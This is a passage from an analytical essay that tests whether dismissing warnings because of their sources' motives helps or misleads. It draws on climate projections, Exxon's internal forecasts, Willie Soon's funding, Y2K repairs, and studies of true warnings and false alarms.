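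Many sceptics distrusted the inquiries too. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a think tank critical of climate policy, argued that the three British investigations were hurried, with unclear terms and panels that weren't independent enough. The university under suspicion had set up two of the investigations. This was a reason to give their verdicts less weight, but it doesn't affect the temperature trend that Russell's team calculated from public data.

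An American investigation dealt with a similar complaint more thoroughly. Mann's university had cleared him of falsifying data without interviewing any of his critics. The inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, found this inadequate and interviewed them in a new investigation. The inspector general's *Closeout Memorandum* reported no evidence that he had falsified or fabricated anything, but it raised concerns about the quality of his statistical methods, which it left to scientific debate. The memorandum doesn't name its subject, but Scientific American identified him as Mann. According to the memorandum, he received no direct funding from the foundation as a lead researcher until late 2001 or 2002. He had published his disputed reconstructions in 1998 and 1999, so he could have hoped for such a grant but didn't yet have one.

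### Old projections against measured warming

Once enough years have passed, people can check a forecast against what happened without knowing the forecaster's motives. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) did this for 17 projections of global temperature, 14 from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the IPCC's first three reports. The paper compared each projection's trend with the trend in measured temperatures from the year of publication to 2017, or to the projection's end if that came sooner. It counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero.

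On this test, ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can be wrong because the model's physics is wrong, or because the modellers guessed wrongly how much people would emit. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollution, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7. They then calculated:

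implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projects 0.30°C of warming per decade because its authors expect forcing to rise by 0.60 per decade. If forcing rises by only 0.36 and the planet warms by 0.18°C, the projected warming is two thirds too high. But the formula gives 1.85°C for both the projection and the real world, so the model correctly represented how strongly the planet responds to forcing. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements.

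The correction can count against a model as well as let modellers blame a miss on emissions. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell matched the measured warming but failed the corrected test. Several other models from the 1970s got the temperature right partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the models too sensitive, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. A model can also be consistent without being exact, because a wide confidence interval makes the test easier to pass.

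The dates of the projections are some evidence against the grant-seeking charge. Thirteen of the 17 came out before 1990, and so before most of the increase in spending that Lindzen complained about. If grant money had pushed forecasts upwards, the later ones should have predicted too much warming. But all seven that failed the simple temperature test date from before 1990, and the four later ones passed both tests. This is only moderate evidence, because the later projections had less time to go wrong.

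The study wasn't disinterested work. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote it, directs the NASA institute where James Hansen produced the projections he presented to the US Congress in 1988, and he writes for RealClimate. Yet the study lists two of Hansen's three 1988 scenarios among those that projected too much warming, including the one Hansen had thought most plausible. It also used five separate temperature records, one of them from Berkeley Earth. Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the existing records, started that project with some of its money coming from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it.

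The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* later extended the comparison to 2020 for some of the projections, and measured warming stayed broadly in line with them. Warming has since sped up. In 2025 a group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds estimated that human activity had warmed the planet at about 0.27°C per decade between 2015 and 2024, compared with an average of 0.19°C in the older academic projections. Ten years is a short period, and cleaner air, which reflects less sunlight, explains part of the increase, but the old projections don't look exaggerated.

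### Exxon's own projections

Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, employed climate scientists and stood to lose a great deal if governments acted on warnings about fossil fuels. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all the warming projections they could find in the company's documents from 1977 to 2003. They tested the resulting 16 projections, from seven internal memos and five published papers, with Hausfather's method.

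| | Academic and government projections | Projections reported by Exxon's scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 17 | 16 |
| Consistent with measured warming | 10 | 10 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 4 |
| Consistent after correcting for forcing | 14 | 12 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.19°C (± 0.03) | 0.20°C (± 0.04) |

The academic average also includes one projection from the IPCC's 2007 report that Hausfather and colleagues left out of their main count because it covered too few years.

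Exxon's scientists projected slightly more warming on average than academics did. Their figures would have been expected to be lower if the hope of grants had inflated the academics' projections. Exxon's memos deserve as much weight as a statement against interest, because the company had nothing to gain by frightening its own managers. One briefing from 1982, labelled as proprietary and for company use only, included a projection of future warming. Internal reports also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

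The agreement is less independent than it looks in the table. Exxon's scientists took four of the 16 projections from other people's work. They built or ran the models behind the other 12, but produced 11 of those with academic co-authors. Exxon paid these scientists, but they used much of the same physics as the academics. As far as Supran and colleagues know, Exxon staff produced only one projection alone. It scored 82% for accuracy, where 100% is perfect and zero is no better than predicting no change, but it narrowly failed the consistency test.

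In public, Exxon cast doubt on the science. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty". In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough for anybody to really know how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, although Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

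Discounting Exxon's public reassurances about climate change because they came from an oil company would have helped people judge the risk, as it did with tobacco companies' reassurances about cigarettes. Exxon was less secretive than the tobacco companies, though, since its scientists published some of their projections in journals. ExxonMobil denies misleading people.

The company's accusers also have interests. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard University supported the study by Supran and colleagues. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to divest from them. These ties are a reason to read their account of the company's intentions carefully, but anyone can check the temperature figures against the public documents.

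### Willie Soon's funders

Environmentalists made a similar charge against sceptics. Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argued that changes in the sun, not carbon dioxide, explain recent warming. In February 2015 campaigners released documents about his funding. Nature News (2015) reported that he had received more than $1.5 million from private funders since 2001. Inside Climate News' *Willie Soon Out of Headlines, but Still in the Crosshairs* lists among his funders ExxonMobil, a Koch foundation that gave $230,000 for a study of the sun, and Southern Company, a coal-burning utility that gave nearly half a million dollars. Soon relied on outside grants for both his salary and his research, so he depended on grants more than most of the professors Lindzen criticised.

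Southern Company's contract let it see and comment on drafts in advance, as General Motors had done with the Bureau of Mines' tests of leaded petrol. Inside Climate News' *Utility Giant Cuts Ties With Willie Soon* reported that the Smithsonian needed the company's written consent to name it in a publication. Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate Change Researcher Received Funds From Fossil Fuel Industry* quotes a *New York Times* count that at least 11 of Soon's papers since 2008 left out the funding, and that at least eight of these seem to have broken the journals' rules. Soon has said that funding doesn't affect his research, The Washington Times (2015) reported. The Smithsonian later tightened its disclosure rules, but Basken reported that its inspector general's review of Soon was confidential.

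After the documents came out, RealClimate examined the quality of Soon's science. It granted that energy companies could in principle have been backing a bold idea that government funders had wrongly turned down. But Soon had matched temperatures to an obsolete reconstruction of the sun's output, and the match almost disappeared when the bloggers used a newer reconstruction and added recent temperatures. His logic was also faulty. Even if the sun does affect Arctic temperatures, carbon dioxide may affect them too, just as food and exercise both affect people's weight.

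Someone who dismissed Soon's conclusion because of his funders would have been nearer the truth, though the sun does have some influence on the climate. But people extended the suspicion to others. The Soon case prompted Raúl Grijalva, a Democratic congressman, to write to seven universities asking about the funding of scientists who had testified to Congress. Lindzen was one of them. Another was Roger Pielke Jr, who accepted that humans are warming the planet but argued that researchers hadn't shown that this was making disasters more costly. The IPCC had said much the same in 2012. Dismissing Pielke along with Soon would have meant rejecting a view that the evidence then supported.

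### Forecasts that deserved doubt

Some alarming climate claims did turn out to be wrong. In December 2009 the former US vice-president Al Gore told a UN climate conference that there was a 75% chance that the Arctic would be completely free of ice during some summer months within five to seven years. The scientist Gore cited said he didn't know where that figure had come from. In September 2016, near the end of Gore's period, more than 4 million square kilometres of ice remained. Arctic ice has shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, but most models at the time of Gore's speech didn't project ice-free summers until much later in the century.

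In its 2007 volume on the effects of warming, the IPCC wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date it had taken from a report by the campaign group WWF. Glacier specialists objected that such thick ice couldn't melt that quickly, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010.

Researchers and journalists also relied heavily on an emissions scenario called RCP8.5, which assumes enormous growth in coal use. Its designers meant it as the high end of a range, but many studies described it as "business as usual", which made extreme outcomes look expected. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this label was misleading. Hausfather had just shown that the old models were mostly sound.

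Campaigners gain attention and donations from frightening forecasts. A listener who for that reason discounted Gore's forecast of an ice-free Arctic by 2016, or WWF's that Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035, would have been nearer the truth. But the same reasoning misled people about the core claim, that greenhouse gases would warm the planet by roughly 0.2°C per decade. Exxon's scientists had also reached that figure, and a sceptic could have accepted it while rejecting those two forecasts and RCP8.5 as the expected future.

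## Y2K consultants who profited from the warning

Many of the people who warned about the year 2000 computer fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, also sold the repairs. Companies and governments may have spent as much as $500 billion on the problem. When 1 January 2000 passed without major disruption, many people decided that greedy consultants had made up the threat.

The warning combined three claims: that computers mishandled dates, that unrepaired computers would fail together and bring down others that relied on them, and that the repairs were worth the money. People who distrusted the consultants were wrong if they denied the date fault, but closer to the truth if they doubted that the disaster would be so large or that the repairs needed to cost so much.

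### How two digits gave the wrong date

Programmers in the 1960s often stored a year as two digits, because computer memory was expensive and a punched card had only 80 columns. To work out somebody's age, a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, the sums were:

in 1999: 99 − 95 = 4

in 2000: 00 − 95 = −95

In January 2000, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy. It had apparently subtracted 95 from 00 and ignored the minus sign.

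Expiry dates caused some failures years before the millennium. In 1997, a machine that compared a card's expiry year, 00, with the current year, 97, could treat the card as having expired 97 years earlier.

Programmers could expand the years in a program to four digits, but then they also had to change every other program that exchanged dates with it. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two-digit years and had the program interpret, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This worked only if all connected systems used the same window, and only until dates passed the end of that window. The remaining option was to buy a new system.

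### What the consultants sold and predicted

Martyn Thomas (2017) argued in a London lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, that the danger was serious and that the repairs had averted it. He had led Deloitte & Touche Consulting Group's Y2K services internationally for several years in the 1990s, so he was defending his own work. For General Motors in Europe alone, Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar and local hotels for its consultants.

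These firms gained when customers believed in the danger, as did the CFC producers who backed a ban when they had substitutes to sell. Thomas admitted that suppliers and consultants had exaggerated the threat to win business. They often recommended replacing a system because that earned them more than repairing it, and some suppliers refused to certify equipment as safe even though they knew it contained no clock. These admissions are better evidence than his praise for the repairs, because they reflect badly on his own trade.

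Nobody knows the total cost of the Y2K work. Thomas gave a range of $300 billion to $500 billion and said it was "not well evidenced". Gartner, a research firm that advised companies on Y2K, predicted as much as $600 billion, but the historian Dylan Mulvin noted in *Distributing liability* (2020) that the true total may have been much lower. Estimates in 1996 put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of a large business program, rising to more than $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, the price fell to a few pennies per line because automated tools became very good at finding and fixing the fault.

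Predictions of the damage varied widely. John Koskinen, who ran the US government's response, said in January 2000 that without the previous two years' work "the world as we knew it would end". Ross Anderson (1999), who taught computer security at Cambridge University and wasn't selling repairs, was more cautious in *The Millennium Bug*. In July 1998 he had told colleagues there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than two days, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He meant the 5% only as a rough order of magnitude, but the possibility had influenced his decision in 1996 to buy a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well.

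### Tests and failures that showed the fault was real

In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. Chrysler's chairman said the company also couldn't have paid its workers, because the time clocks had stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test the following year, and its computers shut down the reactor. Both companies were paying for repairs rather than selling them, so they had no obvious reason to invent a fault.

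The food company Kraft checked 832 of the small computers that control factory machines. It found that 83 of them, or 10%, used dates in some way, and that about three of those 83, or 4%, had problems with the year 2000. The faulty ones made up 0.4% of the 832. A British government campaign had described a failure rate of around 15% as typical in manufacturing, about 40 times as high. Kraft still had reason to worry about three, because it had to stop a production line and destroy the food if it couldn't be sure that the food was properly cooked.

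Customers ran into the fault as well. In July 1997 a Michigan supermarket sued the manufacturer of its cash registers, which it said could crash for up to five hours after reading a card that expired after 1999. The case settled for $250,000. Visa found that a tenth of its card machines couldn't handle such cards and asked banks to stop issuing them temporarily.

The worst documented harm was in British hospitals. From January 2000, a laboratory program in nine of them miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. According to Mulvin, 154 women received incorrect results, and at least two pregnancies were terminated because of the error.

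Not every failure in January 2000 shows what would have happened without repairs. In Winter's *Separating Hype from Reality*, Koskinen cites the loss of a US defence intelligence satellite system as evidence that the work was needed. But Thomas attributes the two and a half hours without satellite data to a faulty Y2K repair, so this failure is better evidence that the repairs carried risks.

Consultants made money from the Y2K warning, but Chrysler could produce the fault by changing a clock. Anyone who took the consultants' profits as evidence that the fault didn't exist was misled.

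### What happened where people did less

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the claim of widespread, cascading failure had already been tested, because some countries and organisations had prepared far less than others. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, the less prepared ones should have suffered far more.

Anderson had noticed the same contrast before the date. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions, while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with much the same equipment, were doing nothing. He wrote that either consultants were getting away with "one of the biggest scams of all time" or some countries were heading for severe disruption.

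Italy was Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. Italy had only minor trouble with the date change. Small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare also reopened in January with few problems.

Italy had done more than its critics thought, however. Bill Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, explained that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million covered only the running costs of its co-ordination office. Thomas quotes estimates by a research company, IDC, of what countries spent in 1999, which an international Y2K centre had compared with the number of telephone lines as a rough guide to how much technology each country used:

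| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines (1997) | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

On these figures, Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, since Americans had started earlier. Italy is therefore good evidence that a country could spend much less without disaster, but weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Small firms and schools come closer to that case, though few ran systems as complicated as a bank's.

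One of the main replies from defenders of the repairs was that less prepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that countries with older equipment should have been hit hardest, since the fault was most common in old programs.

The second reply was that unprepared organisations benefited from other people's work. An article in The Conversation argued that software patches distributed worldwide had protected those who did nothing. Quiggin answered that this didn't fit with earlier claims that everyone had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He asked why Australia hadn't also waited for other people's fixes if that worked.

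Quiggin's first answer is strong for machines and programs unique to their owners. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006) pointed out that owners of old software could find out whether it had the fault only by auditing the code. A patch for Windows couldn't repair a program that a bank had written for itself. But latecomers could use cheap automated tools that others had paid to develop, and learn from other people's accidents. At the end of 1996, a leap year, a date error shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about it in time to override the system by hand. Quiggin's second answer holds for a single country, but if every country had waited, there would have been fewer tools and warnings to share.

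Anderson's survey of Cambridge University gives more direct evidence. More than a hundred departments and colleges checked equipment ranging from office computers to particle accelerators, and reported early in 1999. None of the faults they found would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if staff had ignored them until the new year. Some machines, including radiation counters and burglar alarms, needed patches or replacement. The survey covered only one university, but Anderson published his findings three weeks before 1 January 2000, when being wrong would have embarrassed him.

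Quiggin also used Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle the next year's dates. That implied nearly twice as many in 2000. He argued that since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system during 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero such failures, even without further repairs.

The argument is good but slightly overstated. Suppose there were going to be eight serious failures, each with a 35% chance of happening in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year would be 0.65^8, or about 3%. With only three failures to come, it would be 27%. A quiet 1999 was therefore strong evidence against dozens of serious failures, but much weaker evidence against two or three. Thomas reasoned similarly. He told Columbia Engineering that he was fairly confident by the end of 1999 because there had not been a large and growing number of failures,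 though he still filled his baths with water as a precaution.

Thomas now accepts that computer systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. He also thinks cascades didn't happen partly because the largest companies had repaired their systems. Nobody can observe what would have happened without those repairs, and Mulvin concludes that "we can never be certain what may have happened". But the results from Italy, small firms, Cambridge and 1999 itself all suggest that a listener who discounted forecasts of collapse because they came from people selling repairs was nearer the truth. The score for this claim is "helped", but it is less certain than the score for the fault itself.

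### Was the money needed?

Quiggin thought most organisations should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", repairing programs only after they went wrong. He made an exception for critical systems that had to run without interruption. His best evidence came from the US government's final report, which said that over 70% of companies surveyed had Y2K problems before 2000, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. Officials cited this to explain why so few small firms reported trouble afterwards. Quiggin thought it showed that most of those firms had successfully fixed problems as they occurred.

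Kraft checked 832 controllers and found about three faults, or roughly one for every 277 checks. If nobody would otherwise have noticed a fault before it caused a failure, checking saved money only when the failure would have cost more than about 277 times as much as one check. That could well be true of an industrial oven, but it is very unlikely to be true of a school's fax machine.

Much of the testimony that the money was well spent came from people who had spent it or received it. A senior computing manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, told Goodwin that the tills and parts of the supply chain would have stopped without repairs. He was in a good position to know, but he would have found it awkward to say the repairs were unnecessary. Thomas reports that BP's exploration business thought finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme. He heard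 this from his own consultants, who had found the error.

Quiggin also had an interest, because he had published articles in 1999 predicting that the bug would do little harm, and a verdict that the work was wasted made him look good. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, he accepted that the work had succeeded for large organisations with critical systems. A programmer who had worked on laboratory software commented below it about finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin replied that he agreed such systems needed fixing. His complaint was about the board he had sat on, whose organisation mainly produced reports and was told to check even its microwave ovens.

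The two sides therefore agree about hospitals and banks, but disagree about how much of the remaining work was worth doing. Nobody has settled that with a proper accounting of costs and benefits. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its 17-page official review did not try to compare the two. Companies also got newer equipment and better records of what they owned, some of which they would have paid for anyway. Dismissing the consultants has a mixed record on this third claim. It would have saved a small business from buying things it didn't need, but could have persuaded a hospital to leave a dangerous fault unfixed.

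### Consultants' profits and managers' fear of blame

Programmers warned about the Y2K problem before there was a repair industry, so consultants did not invent it for money. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, warned about two-digit years in 1971. Peter de Jager, the Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" did much to publicise the fault, had first raised it with his boss at IBM in 1978. The boss told him to relax, because somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. De Jager later made Y2K his full-time job, which gave him a career interest in it, but by then he had been worried about it for 15 years.

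Anderson tells a similar story about a bank where he worked in 1986. His manager pointed out that the bank's new accounting software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. The directors had already approved the software, and senior staff were furious. The manager resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually spent a great deal of money fixing the fault.

Quiggin considered the theory that consultants had created the scare for profit and found that it explained little. Many people were making money from repairs by the late 1990s, but they "merely amplified and took advantage of" a concern that was already well developed, and they hadn't lobbied much for government programmes. He thought a stronger incentive was the fear of blame among managers at the organisations paying for the repairs.

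Suppose a company would have to spend £1 million to check and repair a system that has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure would cost £20 million. The expected loss from waiting is £200,000, so the company should wait. But the manager who decides isn't spending his own money, and he may lose his job if he waits and the system fails. If he pays for the repairs and nothing happens, he can say they worked.

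Lawyers and auditors added to the pressure. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients in writing that they would not approve accounts without proof that critical systems were ready. Mulvin found that customers and shareholders had filed at least 16 lawsuits over Y2K by September 1998. Gartner at one point estimated that damages claims could reach $1 trillion, more than its forecast for the cost of repairs. Congress passed a law in July 1999 that limited such claims and gave companies 90 days to fix a fault, but most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998.

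Quiggin thought fear of lawsuits helped explain why English-speaking countries worried most about Y2K, since people there are more likely to sue. He also pointed out that alarming news spreads faster between countries that share a language. Both explanations fit the pattern, so we can't tell from it how much the fear of lawsuits mattered.

Spending on repairs is also weak evidence of the size of the danger, because a manager who is afraid of blame will pay for them whether the danger is large or small. De Jager told Columbia Engineering that companies wouldn't have spent billions just because he had written a scary essay. He said they had tested their systems, hoping to prove him an idiot, and found that he was right. Some companies certainly did this. The companies' test results would have been much better evidence than the spending, but Anderson complained that many organisations refused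 to share them.

Other people had smaller reasons to exaggerate. Some Cambridge departments asked for new computers although others had found that the same models only needed their dates reset, and one wanted a new microwave oven for its staffroom. Some experts may have sincerely forecast disaster because their own experience misled them. A column in Communications of the ACM suggested that computing gurus come to expect trouble everywhere because clients call them in only when a project is in trouble.

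People who called Y2K a consultants' scam identified a real motive, but not the most important one. The historian Zachary Loeb, in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasnt* (2024), observed that people often remember a crisis as a joke when others did what was needed to prevent it. Opponents of climate policy and vaccination have since taken up the same mistake, citing the quiet new year as a reason not to trust experts.

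Dismissing the Y2K warning because of the consultants' motives has a mixed record. Their profits were a fair reason to doubt their forecasts and question their prices, but a poor reason to deny that the date fault existed, which a company could check by setting its computers' clocks forward.

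## Larger counts of true warnings and false alarms

Five famous cases can't show how often warnings about technology prove true. That requires starting with a list of claims and checking how each one turned out, as researchers have done for public warnings, alleged false alarms and thousands of medical studies.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), followed 31 warnings about technology and health that reached the American public between 1948 and 1971. He took them from Edward Lawless's 1977 book of such controversies. Using Lawless's list kept Mazur from picking cases that suited him, and its age meant that scientists had had about thirty years to settle the questions. The cases included asbestos, thalidomide, mercury pollution, X-rays and birth control pills, according to *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*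 (2004), a seminar notice from the research institute Resources for the Future.

Mazur judged each warning true or false by what scientists had since learned. He also recorded features that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the start, such as where the warning came from, what biases its main backers had and how the press covered it. He then looked for features that were more common among the true warnings.

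Of the 31 warnings, 18 proved true and 13 false, so about four in ten were false alarms. This figure is rough because the sample is small. Even if Lawless had chosen the cases at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of true warnings would run from about 41% to 74%.

The clearest sign of a true warning was a reputable scientific source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the institute's magazine, *Resources*, adds that warnings were also more likely to be true when the news wasn't already full of other health scares.

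In Mazur's cases, warnings whose sources or reporters had made unusual efforts to get publicity were right about as often as the rest. The cases therefore don't support the view, which many people hold, that seeking publicity is a sign that a warning is false.

Mazur's record of the backers' biases comes closest to testing motive-based dismissal, but he put a reputable scientific source ahead of an unbiased backer as the hallmark of a true warning. The two overlap because campaigners usually have more of a stake in alarm than university laboratories do. A reader who distrusted campaigners' motives would therefore have judged these 31 cases fairly well, though possibly because campaigners had weaker evidence.

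Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was an important exception. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers already had other scares in mind. Both of Mazur's hallmarks counted against her, but she was right that DDT was harming wildlife.

His verdicts are also open to argument. He counted as false a 1959 alarm about weedkiller on cranberries, which other researchers have classed as undecided. And his list contains only warnings that became public controversies. A reviewer in the magazine *Choice* pointed out that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and later proved true, such as William Mansfield Clark's 1922 letter about lead dust in busy streets. Plenty of baseless warnings must have gone unnoticed too, so nobody knows whether 18 out of 31 overstates or understates how often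 warnings are right.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a trivial or nonexistent risk, and checked how many of the claims were right. Their chapter appeared in the same European Environment Agency volume as Needleman and Gee's chapter on leaded petrol. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had published an earlier version of the study as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

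A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example by banning, restricting or labelling a product. Later evidence also had to give scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose the risk. Hansen and Tickner looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and read the scientific journals only where there were neither.

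Four of the 88 cases met both conditions. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists haven't settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and cancer of the pancreas |
| The critics ignored other risks of the same activity | 7 | Nuclear power |
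| Reducing the risk could create a different one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from passive smoking. Critics had called all three false alarms.

Of the 84 warnings other than the four false alarms, 32 are undecided and 11 are cases in which no regulator acted. Some of those 11 were false, such as the claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, and others were true, such as the warning about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Counting all 43 of these cases as false would bring the false alarms to 47 out of 88, or 53%. Counting only the real risks and the regulatory false alarms gives 4 out of 32, or about 13%.

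The 88 cases came from people arguing that governments regulate too much, and a handful of books supplied most of them. The study therefore measures how often such critics can back up the accusation, and its percentages are not rates for warnings in general.

Hansen and Tickner themselves favour the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it, and they concluded that fear of false alarms "is misplaced". The Agency's first volume, published in 2001, contained only cases in which governments acted too late. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

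Critics objected that the study called some risks real although nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values. The objection has some force, since the study counts benzene in Perrier mineral water as a real risk although American regulators said in 1990 that the amounts posed no significant short-term danger. The study also counts a risk as real if there is a hazard and some exposure to it, but counts a warning as a false alarm only if there is strong evidence that something is harmless, which scientists rarely obtain. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified just one substance as probably not causing cancer.

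So 28 is probably too high. But a case removed from the "real" category for lack of proof becomes undecided, not false, and adding to the four false alarms requires good evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner admitted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the whole list so others could try.

They also suggested that genuine false alarms might be scarce partly because some industries deliberately accuse regulators of overreacting. They had evidence that companies recruit experts to do this. But this evidence can't help classify any of the 88 cases, because an industry would complain about a rule whether or not the rule was needed.

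Two of the four false alarms concerned diseases rather than products. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture wrongly expected a maize blight to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died, President Ford decided to vaccinate every American. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money, and two congressmen implied that vaccine makers stood to make huge profits. The flu never came back, so people who doubted the warning because of these suspected motives were closer to the truth.

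They were right only by luck, though, because the vaccine makers' profits had no bearing on what the virus would do. The warning had come from government scientists, who knew that no new strain had yet appeared without causing a major epidemic. British researchers found a better reason for doubt when they gave the virus to six volunteers and only four fell ill, all mildly. The programme vaccinated 40 million people before officials stopped it because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had heard of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

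### Saccharin and irradiated food

In the other two regulatory false alarms, saccharin and food irradiation, the sellers had an interest in saying that the product was safe, and they were right.

In March 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of it. American law at the time forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals. The Calorie Control Council, which represented makers of diet foods and drinks, campaigned against the ban and ridiculed the study's doses. Congress blocked the ban that November but required a warning label.

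The joke about doses was a weak argument. Researchers give animals large doses on purpose, because a few hundred rats are too few to reveal a rare effect at ordinary doses. Studies of people provided better evidence. In 1975 Bruce Armstrong and Richard Doll, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, reported that diabetics in England and Wales did not die of bladder cancer more often than other people, although they used far more saccharin. In 1980 the US National Cancer Institute published a comparison of about 3,000 bladder-cancer patients with 5,800 other people that found no overall increase in risk.

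Scientists later found that high doses of saccharin form crystals in rats' urine, which injure the bladder, and that human urine has a different chemistry. Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. Hansen and Tickner think the label was reasonable in 1977, because nobody could have known then that the mechanism was specific to rats.

People who dismissed the sweetener makers' reassurance because of their profits were therefore misled. Those who only discounted it could easily correct the mistake by learning from Doll's study of diabetics. But anyone who took the campaign as a sign that the makers were hiding something would have had to explain away good evidence from people with nothing to sell.

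Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. Its promoters had political as well as commercial interests. In the 1950s the US government was looking for peaceful uses of nuclear technology under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, and the Department of Defense paid for much of the research on irradiation. In 1963 the FDA approved irradiated bacon in cans. It withdrew the approval in 1968, after a review of animal studies found harmful effects such as fewer surviving offspring, and gave no further approvals until the 1980s.

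Opponents argued that irradiation creates new chemicals in food, some of which might cause cancer. This was hard to test because researchers couldn't isolate and test each chemical, and animals refused to eat food that had received very high doses. The FDA reviewed more than 400 studies in the early 1980s and found only five good enough to support a finding of safety on their own. But committees in several countries, and the World Health Organization in 1981, concluded that irradiated food was safe. They also found that nearly all the new chemicals occur naturally in food or form during cooking.

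Dismissing the promoters' assurances that irradiated food was safe to eat was a mistake. Their interest was more relevant to whether anyone needed the technology. Critics pointed out that producers could use irradiation to cover up dirty conditions, and that better hygiene might prevent the same illnesses. Hansen and Tickner left open whether irradiation was needed, and limited their verdict to consumers' health because they couldn't rule out risks to workers.

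### Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine

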